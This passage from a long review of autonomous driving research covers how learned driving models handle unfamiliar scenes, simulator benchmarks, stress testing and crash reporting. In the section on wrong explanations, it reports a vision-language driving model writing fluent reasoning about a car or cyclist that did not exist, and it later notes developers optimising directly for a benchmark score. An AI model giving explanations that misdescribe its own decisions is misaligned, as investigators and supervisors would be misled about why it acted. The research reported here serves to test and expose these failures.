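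Of the Indian studies, *MotoVerse* (Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar, 2026) comes closest to a test of transfer. It uses 949 clips cut from more than 50 hours of footage filmed from a motorcycle. Models had to recognise the rider's manoeuvre early and forecast where nearby vehicles would appear in the camera image. Vision-language models trained elsewhere, including some built for driving, mostly scored close to simple baselines on both tasks. Video networks trained on the Indian clips reached most of their final accuracy in recognising a manoeuvre after seeing its first fifth. Lightly retraining a vision-language model sharply improved its recognition of manoeuvres, but its forecasts of other vehicles remained worse than those of conventional predictors.

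This agrees with the Taiwanese result that local data helps a great deal. But the models differ in design as well as in training data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of moving to India. The test also leaves out some of the hardest behaviour, such as weaving through traffic, because each clip had to contain one manoeuvre with a clear beginning.

Hand-written driving rules don't transfer well to new places either. Chen and colleagues tested two rule-based planners in simulation on the Taiwanese recordings. One caused collisions in 7.4 percent of scenarios, compared with 1.6 percent on a standard set, and the other in 4.0 percent, compared with 0.6 percent. For both planners, far more of the collisions with riders and pedestrians were side contacts than frontal ones. Some of these collisions may be artificial, because the simulator moved all other road users along their recorded paths,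 so they could not swerve to avoid a crash.

### When other drivers respond to the car

Many planners assume that other people's future movements are already fixed, and replayed traffic is an extreme case of this assumption. In 2010 Trautman and Krause described how it stops a robot from crossing a crowd, which they called the freezing robot problem. The robot forecasts each person separately, and the forecasts spread out with time until they cover every way through. The robot then stops, although people would have made room for it.

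Better forecasts of each person do not solve this problem. In a dense enough crowd, the gap the robot needs will open only when the robot moves towards it. Trautman and Krause therefore forecast the robot and the people jointly, with each making room for the others. In a later trial in a university cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues found that a planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as theirs. Ignoring people's responses therefore made the robot less safe as well as slower.

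At a lane closure, a car that treats a truck's path as fixed may find no gap and stop at the cones while traffic behind it is still moving at 65 miles an hour. A car that expects the truck to yield may pull out in front of it when it doesn't. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley designed a planner that predicts how a human driver will respond to each thing the car might do. It could edge the car in front of someone to make them slow down, and people in a driving simulator did respond to it. But the method can be unsafe when its prediction is wrong, as it would be for a tired truck driver who doesn't notice the car.

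A network can learn that response wrongly from recordings. People usually merge once the truck has begun to leave room, so merging and a slowing truck appear together in the data. The network may learn that merging causes trucks to slow, just as one network learned to treat a lit brake lamp as a reason to brake. To find out what the truck does when a car merges before it has begun to leave room, someone has to test such merges on the road or in a simulator with realistic trucks.

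In slow, dense traffic, a car can test with little risk whether the scooter beside it will give way. It moves forward half a metre and stops if the scooter doesn't yield, which is roughly how people negotiate such streets. The same test is much riskier on a freeway, where the car is travelling at 29 metres per second.

Tests show the trade-off between boldness and caution. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 230 unusual scenarios in which language models control what people and vehicles do. On the scenarios most likely to end in a collision, the learned Diffusion Planner scored 0.94 for progress but 0.43 for safety, where 1 is best. PDM Hybrid, which combines rules with a learned part, scored 0.86 for progress and 0.77 for safety. PLUTO, another planner with a learned core, scored 0.92 and 0.66.

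In other scenarios, Gu and colleagues let a language model advise a simple rule-based planner. Letting the model order a stop cut the penalty for entering forbidden areas or disobeying traffic police from 0.56 to 0.15. But progress also fell from 0.60 to 0.40, a mild form of freezing, and the overall score dropped. The collision results probably make assertive driving look more dangerous than it is, because the pedestrians in them followed paths generated in advance and could not step back.

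A network can also depend on other vehicles in ways unrelated to negotiation. When Jeon and colleagues removed every other vehicle from their simulated scenes, both their imitation model and one trained by reinforcement learning left the road more often, even though an empty road should have been easier. The models had apparently been using other cars to infer where the road went, which would make them less reliable on an empty freeway at night.

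### Why an orderly road can be less forgiving

Traffic on a freeway is much more regular than in central Chennai. Nearly everyone keeps to a lane and travels in the same direction, so the average forecast should be better. But a car on a freeway also needs its forecasts earlier. The distance it takes to stop is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The table below compares the two kinds of road, assuming firm braking of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second. The last row applies the earlier estimate of random acceleration to another car.

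| | City street, 25 mph | Freeway, 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the delay | 5.6 m | 14.5 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 10.4 m | 70.4 m |
| Total stopping distance | 16 m | 85 m |
| Time to stop | 2.4 s | 5.3 s |
| Spread in another car's position by then | 0.9 m | 3.2 m |

The city car stops in 16 metres, but the freeway car is still doing 64 miles an hour after that distance. If a slippery surface halves the braking, the freeway car's stopping distance grows to 155 metres, but the cones of the lane closure came into view only 150 metres ahead.

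Scooter riders who weave between cars in Chennai are hard to predict, but in slow traffic a car can usually stop within a few metres when a rider moves unexpectedly. This short stopping distance protects the people in the car better than the riders. Paturkar and colleagues note that riders make up a disproportionate share of road deaths in many countries with this kind of traffic.

Cut-ins are routine on freeways. If two cars travel at 65 miles an hour and can brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of at least 14.5 metres to cover its half-second delay. If a driver cuts in 10 metres ahead and then brakes hard, the car behind cannot avoid a collision by braking alone. It has to anticipate the cut-in or widen the gap at once, and formal rules for guaranteed safe distances are meant to ensure that it does. Learned models may detect the danger too late. In the near-collisions that Jeon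 and colleagues studied, their imitation model clearly registered the dangerous vehicle only in about the last second, during which a car at freeway speed travels about 29 metres.

Debris presents the opposite difficulty. A strip of tyre lying in the lane is easy to predict, but the car has to see it in time and recognise it as a hazard. If the car does so at 60 metres and can only brake, it will hit the strip at about 39 miles an hour. Had it been travelling at 25 miles an hour, it would have stopped 44 metres short of the strip.

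Wrong-way drivers travel fast and hardly appear in any training set. Two cars approaching each other at 65 miles an hour close a gap of 300 metres in just over five seconds, slightly less time than either needs to stop. Even if the automated car stops completely, the other may still hit it, so it has to predict which lane the other driver will use and leave that lane early. A predictor that relies on the map may assign almost no probability to a car travelling against the direction of its lane. Even the crudest forecast, that the approaching car will keep its current speed and direction, would probably be more accurate.

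## Do learned drivers handle situations they were never shown?

A network whose training drives contained no wrong-way driver might still avoid one. It has learned from ordinary traffic how quickly gaps close and how to change lanes, and it may only need to combine the two. Researchers use the term generalisation for correct behaviour in situations missing from the training data. If large driving networks generalise well, the long tail of rare events is much less of a threat, because nobody has to record them all.

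Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that learned drivers can handle situations they were never shown, much as language models gain a broad command of language from huge amounts of text. They say that networks trained on millions of hours of fleet driving respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and odd pedestrian behaviour, although no engineer programmed those responses. They describe Cosmos, NVIDIA's model for simulating traffic, as recombining what it knows by breaking complicated events down into familiar physical interactions. Zheng and colleagues measured a small example of recombination in a driving network, which coped with swerving at highway speed after learning fast driving and slow swerving separately.

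Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute the better generalisation of large models to training on far more situations. But wider exposure mostly reduces the number of situations that are new to the network, which is different from coping with new ones. A construction zone, for example, is hardly new to a network whose fleet has passed thousands of them. For rare cases, Nebot and Berrio Perez rely on reinforcement learning, but that stage also trains on cases that someone has already collected or generated.

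### What Tesla's fleet figures can show

Nebot and Berrio Perez take their main operational evidence from a Tesla chart on non-highway driving. The chart shows about 5.1 million miles per major collision with the supervised system engaged and 0.7 million for a US benchmark, which is the basis for the claim that the system is seven times safer than an average driver. The ratio falls to 1.7 when the comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves with modern safety features. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the figures indicative rather than definitive because Tesla has not shown how it accounts for who uses the system, where, and in what conditions.

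The figures are even weaker evidence of generalisation, because they measure the car and its supervisor together. Suppose a car met a new kind of situation every 50,000 miles and always failed in a way that would cause a major collision, but drivers prevented 99 of every 100 of these collisions. The fleet would then have one such collision per 5 million miles, which is about Tesla's figure. The chart is therefore consistent with a network this bad at new situations, though nobody has shown that Tesla's is.

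Australia and New Zealand are a closer test, because traffic there keeps left and junctions mirror American ones. Tesla's supervised system drives in both countries, but Tesla adapted the network for them first, and Nebot and Berrio Perez do not say how much local driving that took. They report that the system does not consistently choose its lane early enough before a turn, particularly in countries where traffic keeps left.

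To test generalisation properly, researchers have to know what the training data contained. Outsiders don't know that for a commercial fleet, but they can find out in a simulator.

### A hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is such a test, built in CARLA. Developers usually train and test models on the same kinds of CARLA scenario, so a high score may reflect memorization. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes, which average 219 metres in length. One route in each pair is standard CARLA driving. The other has the same road and traffic but adds a change from one of 17 new scenario classes, such as an animal crossing the road or a construction site with parts missing. Developers are not allowed to train on the new scenarios, but they can start from models pretrained on text and images from the internet.

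Besides the driving score, Gerstenecker and colleagues report the success rate, which is the share of routes that a model completes without an offence. They combine the two as a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate ÷ (driving score + success rate)

Seven learned models were tested three times each. On the changed routes, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 percent and the combined score by 16.3 percent, relative to the familiar routes. SimLingo, for example, succeeded on 79.3 percent of the familiar routes and 55.0 percent of the changed ones, a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6 percent in relative terms.

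Comparing models by relative drop makes weak ones look better than they are. Orion's combined score fell by only 7.7 percent, from 52.5 to 48.5, while SimLingo's fell by 23.1 percent but was still higher, at 62.2. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore limited their closer analysis to the four models that scored above 70 on familiar routes. Of these, HiP-AD uses six cameras, SimLingo uses one, and TransFuser++ uses a camera with lidar. PlanT 2.0 uses no sensors because the simulator gives it the exact positions of objects.

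| What changed | Example | Correct response | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something irrelevant appeared | Construction site beside the road | Drive on | −4.4% |
| The reason to brake looked different | Animal instead of a pedestrian | Slow down or stop | −7.2% |
| The obstacle to steer around looked different | Construction site without its warning sign | Go around it | −33.6% |
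| The situation required new behaviour | Both lanes blocked | Stop and wait | −53.6% |

The small drop for braking is encouraging because it supports the argument that what a learned driver picks up from one hazard can help it handle another, and many freeway hazards do require braking. The transfer had limits, though. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles. Some of the measured failures were mild. Snow or stickers on stop signs raised SimLingo's rate of stop-sign offences from 6 to 33 percent, but the car still recognised the signs and stopped too far from the line.

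The models did much worse when a route required new behaviour. Some of these routes had a wall across the road, and the car had to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removed it. All four models scored around 100 on the matching familiar routes and zero on the walls. Four of the five walls carried a full-size picture of a road. In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and correctly identified a vehicle in the picture. The fifth wall was plain brick, and no run succeeded there either, since the combined score was zero, so the pictures cannot fully explain the failures. TransFuser++ also failed, although its lidar measures distance and a printed road should not fool it.

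For the walls, the blocked roads and the pedestrians walking in the lane, the matching familiar route is an empty road, which is much easier to drive. Some of the 53.6 percent drop would therefore appear even if the harder task were familiar. The drop shows that the models had not learned to stop and wait, which is unsurprising because CARLA's standard scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can get past. It does not show that a small change destroyed a skill they had. The construction sites provide better evidence of that, because both routes in a pair call for the same manoeuvre.

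### How a model can detect an obstacle and still hit it

On one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its path but planned to continue at full speed. This can happen because the network outputs its detections and its driving plan separately. It is trained to place boxes around vehicles and to plan what the expert did, but nothing in this design forces the plan to avoid the boxes. The training drives never included waiting at a complete blockage, so the network had no example that linked a box across the whole road to a long stop.

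PlanT 2.0 is a clearer example because faulty perception cannot explain its errors. On blocked roads its combined score fell by 69.5 percent, the largest drop of the four. It scored 100 at standard construction sites but zero when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the large construction warning in place. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because cones usually stand there. The model had learned to change lanes when small objects appeared in a certain arrangement, without checking whether its own lane was free.

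TransFuser++ depended on a different cue. When the main warning sign was removed from construction sites, its score fell from 33.15 to zero, while SimLingo's fell from 75.74 to 56.12. Gerstenecker and colleagues think TransFuser++ had memorised how the standard site looks to lidar. Relying on such cues is the same kind of error as braking because the brake lamp is lit. It matters for freeway closures, where crews arrange cones in many ways and passing trucks knock some over.

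Other failures began in perception. When unfamiliar objects blocked part of the lane, the four models scored between 11 and 23. TransFuser++ placed no box around one large obstacle that was plainly visible in its lidar data. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD also often drew the box for an oddly parked car in the orientation usual in CARLA, yet sometimes steered past the car safely. Engineers therefore can't reliably predict from the boxes what the car will do.

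### Did the rule-based planner generalise?

Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a planner with hand-written rules, whose combined score fell by only 1.7 percent, from 96.3 to 94.6. But the simulator gave the planner perfect information about the scene, and the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. They included it mainly to check that the routes were solvable, which the result confirms. The result cannot show how rules cope with a situation that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

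PlanT 2.0 also had perfect information and lost 25 percent, so information alone does not explain the rule-based planner's result. Measuring how much the extra rules contributed would require running the planner's original version on the same routes, and Gerstenecker and colleagues report no such run.

Gu and colleagues offer a fairer comparison. They adapted none of the planners, learned or rule-based, to SemanticPlan, their set of unusual scenarios. On the collision-prone scenarios, PDM Hybrid scored 0.651 overall and its purely rule-based version scored 0.644. PLUTO, which relies much more on learning, came next with 0.616. The other learned planners scored between 0.242 and 0.380, less than the 0.409 scored by a simple rule for keeping a gap.

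Carefully designed rules therefore transferred at least as well as learning did here, but the lead over PLUTO is small. SemanticPlan also gives every planner a list of objects and a map, so it leaves out the perception errors that affected the models in Fail2Drive. Its scenarios aren't paired with familiar versions, so it measures how well a planner handles unusual scenes but not how much the unfamiliarity lowers its performance.

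### How far the results carry beyond the simulator

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results transfer to real roads. CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, and its standard scenarios reuse a small set of objects. Defenders of end-to-end driving can fairly reply that a network trained on only a few kinds of obstacle has little chance to learn what obstacles have in common, whereas a fleet records thousands of kinds. Fail2Drive shows that a high score on a familiar benchmark does not prove that a model has learned such concepts. However, it tests research models trained on narrow data, so it cannot refute the claim that scale produces better concepts.

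They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. Calling it necessary seems too strong, except for models trained in CARLA. A network trained on real video might fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial, just as other models have failed when moved to a different simulator.

The test is also small. With a hundred pairs spread over 17 classes, each class has about six, so its result can depend on a few streets. The average route is too short to include both the approach to a freeway closure and the merge, since a car at 65 miles an hour would cover it in less than eight seconds. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) adds that comparing two conditions shows whether performance drops but not where the behaviour changes. It proposes varying one measured factor in many steps instead. For a construction site, that could mean widening the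 gaps between the cones a little at a time until the car drives through.

### Models that put the scene into words

Driving data probably contains no crocodiles or roads printed on walls, but the internet has pictures and descriptions of both. This is the main reason to build vision-language-action models. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on driving. The model turns the camera image into tokens, like those it uses for words, and processes them with its route instructions. It typically writes a short text about the scene, one token at a time, before it outputs a path. Each output can depend on earlier ones, so a sentence such as "the lane ahead is closed" can influence the path.

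Kannan (2026) argues in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that a car has to think through an unfamiliar situation as a person would. Motional, the driverless-car developer where Kannan is a vice president, has released a dataset to teach cars to do this. Its 20,000 clips of unusual events, including debris, lane closures and wrong-way driving, total 105 hours, about 1 percent of the human driving that Motional searched. Each of the 247,000 written annotations describes where things are, why an action is right, or what would follow from a different action. For a line of cones, the annotations might state that the cones cross the right-hand lane, that the car should therefore merge left, and that driving between them could endanger a road crew.

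Such annotations could help with the fault in PlanT 2.0 because they state the reason for a manoeuvre, which the network would otherwise have to infer from the scene. However, Kannan's post gives no test results. Success on clips similar to the training data would show only better coverage, since the model was trained on those events. Testing whether it had learned to reason about new events would require events left out of the dataset.

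Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a larger attempt, NVIDIA's Alpamayo, as a single open-source "reasoning model" with about 10 billion parameters that turns sensor data into steering and braking. They report no test results for it either. In NVIDIA's design, a monitor hands control to a conventional rule-based system when the model's confidence falls. This would help less if the model planned full speed towards a blocked road with high confidence.

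### Does the language help?

On Fail2Drive, SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, had a larger drop (23.1 percent) than TransFuser++ (16.5 percent) or HiP-AD (15.1 percent). Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that vision-language pretraining does not necessarily help a model generalise. The models also differ in their sensors and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of language.

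Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, isolated the effect of the text SimLingo writes by running the model with and without it. The model can skip the text and produce a path directly from its internal numbers. On Bench2Drive, writing text clearly improved the driving on 14.5 percent of routes, made it worse on 23.6 percent and had no clear effect on the rest. The success rate was 66.9 percent with text at every step and 69.6 percent with none.

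Ling and colleagues then trained a very small network, called a gate, to decide at each step from SimLingo's internal numbers whether text was worth writing. The resulting system, BLUE, wrote text for about a fifth of the steps and raised the success rate to 76.2 percent. Simple rules that turned language on for complex routes reached 71.4 percent at best, though they should have done nearly as well as BLUE if language mainly supplied common sense for difficult scenes. SimLingo also did worse with a gate trained on another vision-language-action model than with its own. Whether language helps therefore seems to depend at least as much on the quirks of the model as on the difficulty of the scene.

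On Fail2Drive's changed routes, BLUE succeeded 59.0 percent of the time and SimLingo 55.0 percent. But BLUE also did better on the familiar routes, so its relative drop in the combined score was 22.7 percent, almost the same as before. Choosing when to use language improved the model's driving in general but did very little to help it generalise.

In tests by Gu and colleagues, a language model that also drew on world knowledge advised a simple rule-based planner. It was not a vision-language-action model, because the planner still controlled the speed. Its advice raised the overall score from 0.353 to 0.389 in scenes that required judgements such as when to honk or how to obey a traffic officer. Most of the gain came from honking to clear the way, but the car also began to honk at people it should have left alone. The penalty for entering forbidden areas or disobeying police barely changed,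 from 0.574 to 0.561, unless the model could order the car to stop. The model's world knowledge may well have included the meaning of a police officer's signals, but it had little effect on how the car responded to them.

### When the explanation is wrong

Nebot and Berrio Perez hope that models of this kind will explain their decisions in plain language, so that a supervisor knows why the car braked. But when a group of people walked along the lane ahead of SimLingo, its text often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist. In one such case the car slowed down, as it would behind a real vehicle, but then hit the pedestrians. SimLingo had collisions 87 percent of the time across these routes, and its combined score fell from 98.50 to 19.68.

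The invented vehicle probably comes from the training text, where cars that slow down on an open road are usually following something. A sentence can therefore sound sensible and match the car's speed but still describe the road incorrectly. An investigator who trusted such a sentence after a crash would look for a nonexistent cyclist.

The text may also have little effect on the driving. On about 62 percent of the Bench2Drive routes, SimLingo drove about equally well whether or not it wrote anything, so it didn't need the text there to produce the behaviour the text seemed to explain. To test whether a particular explanation matters, researchers could change the sentence and see whether the path changes. These results don't measure how often explanations and actions disagree, but they show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a sound decision.

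### The cost of thinking at freeway speed

Writing text takes time. Ling and colleagues measured an average of 1.4 seconds per step for SimLingo and 3.4 seconds for CriticVLA, a similar model. With the firm braking assumed earlier, a car at 65 miles an hour would need 111 metres to stop after a 1.4-second delay and 170 metres after a 3.4-second delay. The cones of the lane closure came into view at 150 metres, which is too short a distance to stop after the longer delay.

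Faster hardware and less text both reduce the delay. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a delay of about 0.54 seconds for SimLingo on a newer graphics card, using inputs prepared in advance. BLUE averaged 0.55 seconds in the slower setting by skipping most of the text. But its longest delays hardly changed, because a step that includes text takes as long as before. If the model writes text just when something unexpected appears, these long delays occur when the car has the least time to react.

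The driving scores do not include this delay, because the simulator pauses traffic until the model finishes. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, simulated time advanced at less than 4 percent of real speed with SimLingo. On a road, the truck alongside would have kept moving. Waymo avoids the delay by using its language model only for slower, advisory input, which works for a burning vehicle visible from far away but much less well for a car that cuts in 10 metres ahead.

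### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Ling and colleagues also compile Fail2Drive results for models not in the original test. The table shows combined scores for the four strongest original models, followed by five newer ones.

| Model | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
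| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| AlignDrive | 75.2 | 65.5 | 12.9% |
| BevAD | 85.3 | 74.9 | 12.2% |
| BLUE | 84.8 | 65.6 | 22.7% |
| TFv6 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 18.4% |
| BridgeDrive | 93.3 | 78.3 | 16.0% |

Newer models drive better in unfamiliar situations. The best score on the changed routes rose from 67.5 to 78.3, and BridgeDrive succeeded on 75 percent of them, compared with 61 percent for TransFuser++. But newer models also improved on the familiar routes, so the gap has hardly closed. The five newer models lost 16.4 percent on average on the changed routes, compared with 16.3 percent for the original seven. BevAD is a promising exception, because it matched TFv6 on the changed routes using only cameras, despite scoring lower on the familiar ones.

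Newer vision-language-action models do not perform notably better. Huang and colleagues report success rates, averaged over familiar and changed routes, of 64.0 percent for AutoMoT, a 2026 model, and 67.2 percent for SimLingo.

The largest recent gains on the changed routes came from software that supervises a driving model without retraining it. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), rule-based checks and a recovery planner raised one model's success rate on those routes from 52.7 to 81.0 percent, though a recovery decision can take seconds.

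## How are rare failures found and their risk measured?

Researchers invented the printed walls and crocodiles used to test learned driving systems in CARLA. A company with cars on real roads also has to find situations that nobody on its staff has thought of, and estimate how often its cars will encounter them and fail. It can search its own recordings, search simulated traffic, or use reports from people who saw something go wrong.

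### Mining the fleet's recordings

Almost everything a fleet records is uneventful. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched one batch of 6,391,012 miles for unusual scenes. Software had already labelled the road layout and the movements of other road users in the recordings. Engineers wrote rules to find patterns in these labels, such as a vehicle cutting across the car's lane, and used Google's language model Gemini to look for odd objects. These automatic steps kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then accepted 30 percent of what was left, or about 0.03 percent of the original distance. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for a competition based on the data, gives the share as below 0.003 percent, but the mileage figures support 0.03 percent.

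That is roughly one mile in 3,100. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles, so most experienced drivers have encountered scenes like these. Road deaths are about 30,000 times rarer. The collection therefore covers the more common part of the long tail, and a model that handled all of it could still fail in the rarer situations that lead to deaths.

Waymo released 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, sorted into 11 categories.

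| Category | Scenes that qualify |
|---|---|
| Construction | Closures that change the route, uniformed people directing traffic, damaged surfaces |
| Intersections | Turns with a poor view, drivers who break traffic rules, cable cars |
| Pedestrians | People who are hard to see or who behave unexpectedly |
| Cyclists | Groups of cyclists, or one who loses control |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | Freeway merges, passing a blocked vehicle, vehicles that come too close |
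| Single-lane manoeuvres | Overtaking on narrow roads, open car doors |
| Cut-ins | A vehicle crossing sharply into the car's path |
| Foreign object debris | Boxes, glass, animals, flooded roads |
| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over |
| Spotlight | Hard scenes that people selected with Gemini's help |
| Others | Anything else |

Freeways feature most among the cut-ins. Only 1.7 percent of the driving is on ramps that lead onto them.

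The reviewers checked only the scenes that the filters kept. Xu and colleagues give no estimate of how many unusual scenes the search missed, and these could include some of the worst. For example, if the labelling software fails to detect a line of cones, a search rule based on cones will miss that recording.

### Scoring a plan against human ratings

The dataset is also a test for end-to-end models. For each test scene, trained raters pick the moment when the car has to make a decision, and a prediction model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. The raters choose three paths, including at least one good one, and score each out of 10. They take off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency.

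The model under test sees the scene up to that moment and outputs its own path. Its Rater Feedback Score depends on how close this path comes to a rated one:

score = rating × 0.1^(excess)

The excess is zero if the model's path lies within a set tolerance of the rated path. Otherwise it is the distance beyond the tolerance, divided by the tolerance. At speeds above about 25 miles an hour, the tolerance is 1.0 metre sideways and 4.0 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. If raters gave a path 10 and the model's path is 2.16 metres to one side of it after five seconds, the excess is 0.2 and the score at that point is 6.3. The test uses the best match among the three rated paths, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

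These tolerances are wide for a lane closure. In a standard lane, a path that drifts 1.7 metres off centre after five seconds would put the car 0.8 metres over the line, into the cones or the truck, and could still get full marks. A path that led straight into a work crew would score at least 4.

Waymo held no formal competition in 2026 but kept its leaderboards open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. Poutine, a vision-language model, scored highest among the 2025 competition entries with a published report, at 7.986. RAP reached 8.043 later that year by combining two trained versions of its network. *DriveMA* (2026) reported 8.079 in May 2026. The highest score published since then is 8.135, which *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reported in October. Its method adjusts how strongly a vision-language-action model's written reasoning influences its path. In November, *GGDriver*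 (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 8.110 for a model with no language component. Its comparison includes RAP's 8.043 but omits the 8.135. The developers reported all these scores themselves, from tests on scenes whose ratings Waymo keeps hidden.

The top published score has risen by about 0.15 points since the 2025 competition, but some of that gain may come from optimizing for the score itself. Poutine's developers used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, and GGDriver learned to rank its candidate paths by it. Scores also remain lower on harder scenes. DriveMA's smaller version scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on the Spotlight scenes.

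GGDriver scored higher on construction scenes (8.768) than on scenes with cyclists (7.854), and another system reached 8.949 on construction scenes. These scores are weak evidence that either system can handle freeway closures, because the test checks a single five-second plan with a tolerance wide enough to include some paths through the cones.

Waymo's researchers defend the score in the supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026), the later conference version of the paper. They made a simulated car follow the rated paths while the vehicles around it reacted. The path the raters scored highest was also the best by closed-loop measures in 82 percent of cases, while the path chosen by path error was the best in 51 percent. This is good evidence that the raters judge well, but the simulated car drove only paths that people had rated, so the experiment did not test the tolerances, which determine the score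 of every other path.

Sun and colleagues compared planned paths with an expert's in 151 of these scenes and found problems with the tolerances. Even among the highest-scoring paths, 40 percent added some threat. One path with a perfect 10 failed to yield to a cyclist, and another headed for the edge of the road. All four researchers also worked on DriveMA and had done well on the test they were criticising.

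### Searching in simulation

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. Researchers at Stanford developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software, and Koren and colleagues applied it to cars in 2018. At each moment of a simulated drive, a search program chooses small disturbances, such as a pedestrian's next movement or an error in a sensor reading. The driving system responds, and the simulation moves forward. The program needs no access to the inside of the driving system, so it can test a neural network as easily as hand-written code. It then calculates a total for the drive:

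total = sum of log(probability of each disturbance) − large penalty if there was no crash

Reinforcement learning adjusts the program's choices to raise this total. Suppose one crash requires a pedestrian to make a single move that one person in 1,000 would make, and another requires ten moves in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance. Their totals, using natural logarithms, are −6.9 and −23.0, so the first crash scores higher because it is far more likely to happen. When Koren and colleagues tested a car approaching a crosswalk, deep reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than an older tree-search method did, and used the simulator less.

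The result is an example of a crash, without an estimate of how often crashes of all kinds would happen. Rare-event simulation provides that estimate. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied it to two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California. Five other vehicles shared the road with the tested car, driven by networks that had learned from recordings of real traffic there. The procedure, called the cross-entropy method, works like this:

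1. Draw several thousand traffic situations at random from a model of normal traffic, and simulate each one.
2. Pick out the most dangerous 1 percent, judged by how close in time the car came to a collision.
3. Shift the random draw towards situations like those, and repeat.
4. Draw a final sample from the shifted model, count the dangerous events, and give each one a weight.

The weight is the probability of the situation in normal traffic divided by its probability in the shifted model. If the shifted model produces a certain cut-in 1,000 times as often as normal traffic does, each crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The weights correct for this exaggeration, provided the model of normal traffic is right and the shifted model leaves out no dangerous situation.

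O'Kelly and colleagues obtained 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling did, but the advantage is smaller once the simulated drives used in the search are counted. For a car that relied on lidar, their method put the chance of the rarest event at 19.8 in a million after 100,000 final drives, with a standard error of 8.9. Ordinary sampling with 100,000 drives gave 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14.1. But the search had already taken about 500,000 drives, and ordinary sampling with all 600,000 would have cut the error to roughly 5. The method was worthwhile for a network that drove from camera images. The search took only 20,000 drives, and the method reduced the error from 46 to 18 in a million with 50,000 final drives.

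### How simulated crashes can mislead

A search for failures finds the events that its measure of danger scores as worst. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes score as more dangerous than frontal crashes. Their search therefore produced many sideswipes. An engineer who took these results at face value would spend too much time on side contacts because of the reference point used in the measurement.

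The estimate also depends on the traffic model. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few violent manoeuvres, so their probabilities in the model are guesses. If sudden cut-ins are five times too rare in the model, the estimated rate of crashes from them will be five times too low. O'Kelly and colleagues reply that the search can still find dangerous scenes when the model is wrong. They are right, so the method is more trustworthy for finding faults than for measuring risk.

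The search program is solely responsible for some of the crashes it finds. On Interstate 80, the program learned to box the car in and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20 percent. Even a perfect driver would crash in some of those situations, so someone still has to decide which crashes show a fault in the car.

The simulator also limits which failures a search can find. The Interstate 80 scene contained six vehicles and no cones, so no number of runs would have revealed that a car drives into lanes closed off by cones.

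### Reports from the road

NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes in which an ADS was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. This window keeps a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed control to a person just before impact. For driver-assistance systems, the order covers only more serious crashes, such as those that deploy an airbag or send someone to hospital.

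The crash reports contain no mileage, so they don't give a crash rate on their own. They also include only crashes the company knows about, and a maker whose cars send back little data may never learn of a crash. Because the order covers crashes, it did not apply to the 24 times Waymo cars entered closed lanes without hitting anything. Evidence of those entries came from Waymo's reviews, police and a frightened rider.

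Fixed cameras can catch such failures more consistently. In late 2025, the Austin school district reported that cameras on its buses had recorded about 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars. Cameras like these could also show how often the cars stopped correctly, a count that is missing for lane closures. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a formal notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices should add a record of some violations that end without a crash.

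All of these sources depend on someone seeing the failure. If a car drives through an empty work zone at night, the only record may be the car's own, and software that failed to recognise the closure will not flag the drive as unusual. A company could find some of these cases by comparing its cars' routes with road agencies' lists of planned closures. The same comparison would show how many closures the cars handled well.

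### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. It may simply have been lucky. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. With 95 percent confidence, therefore,

rate ≤ 3 ÷ *n*

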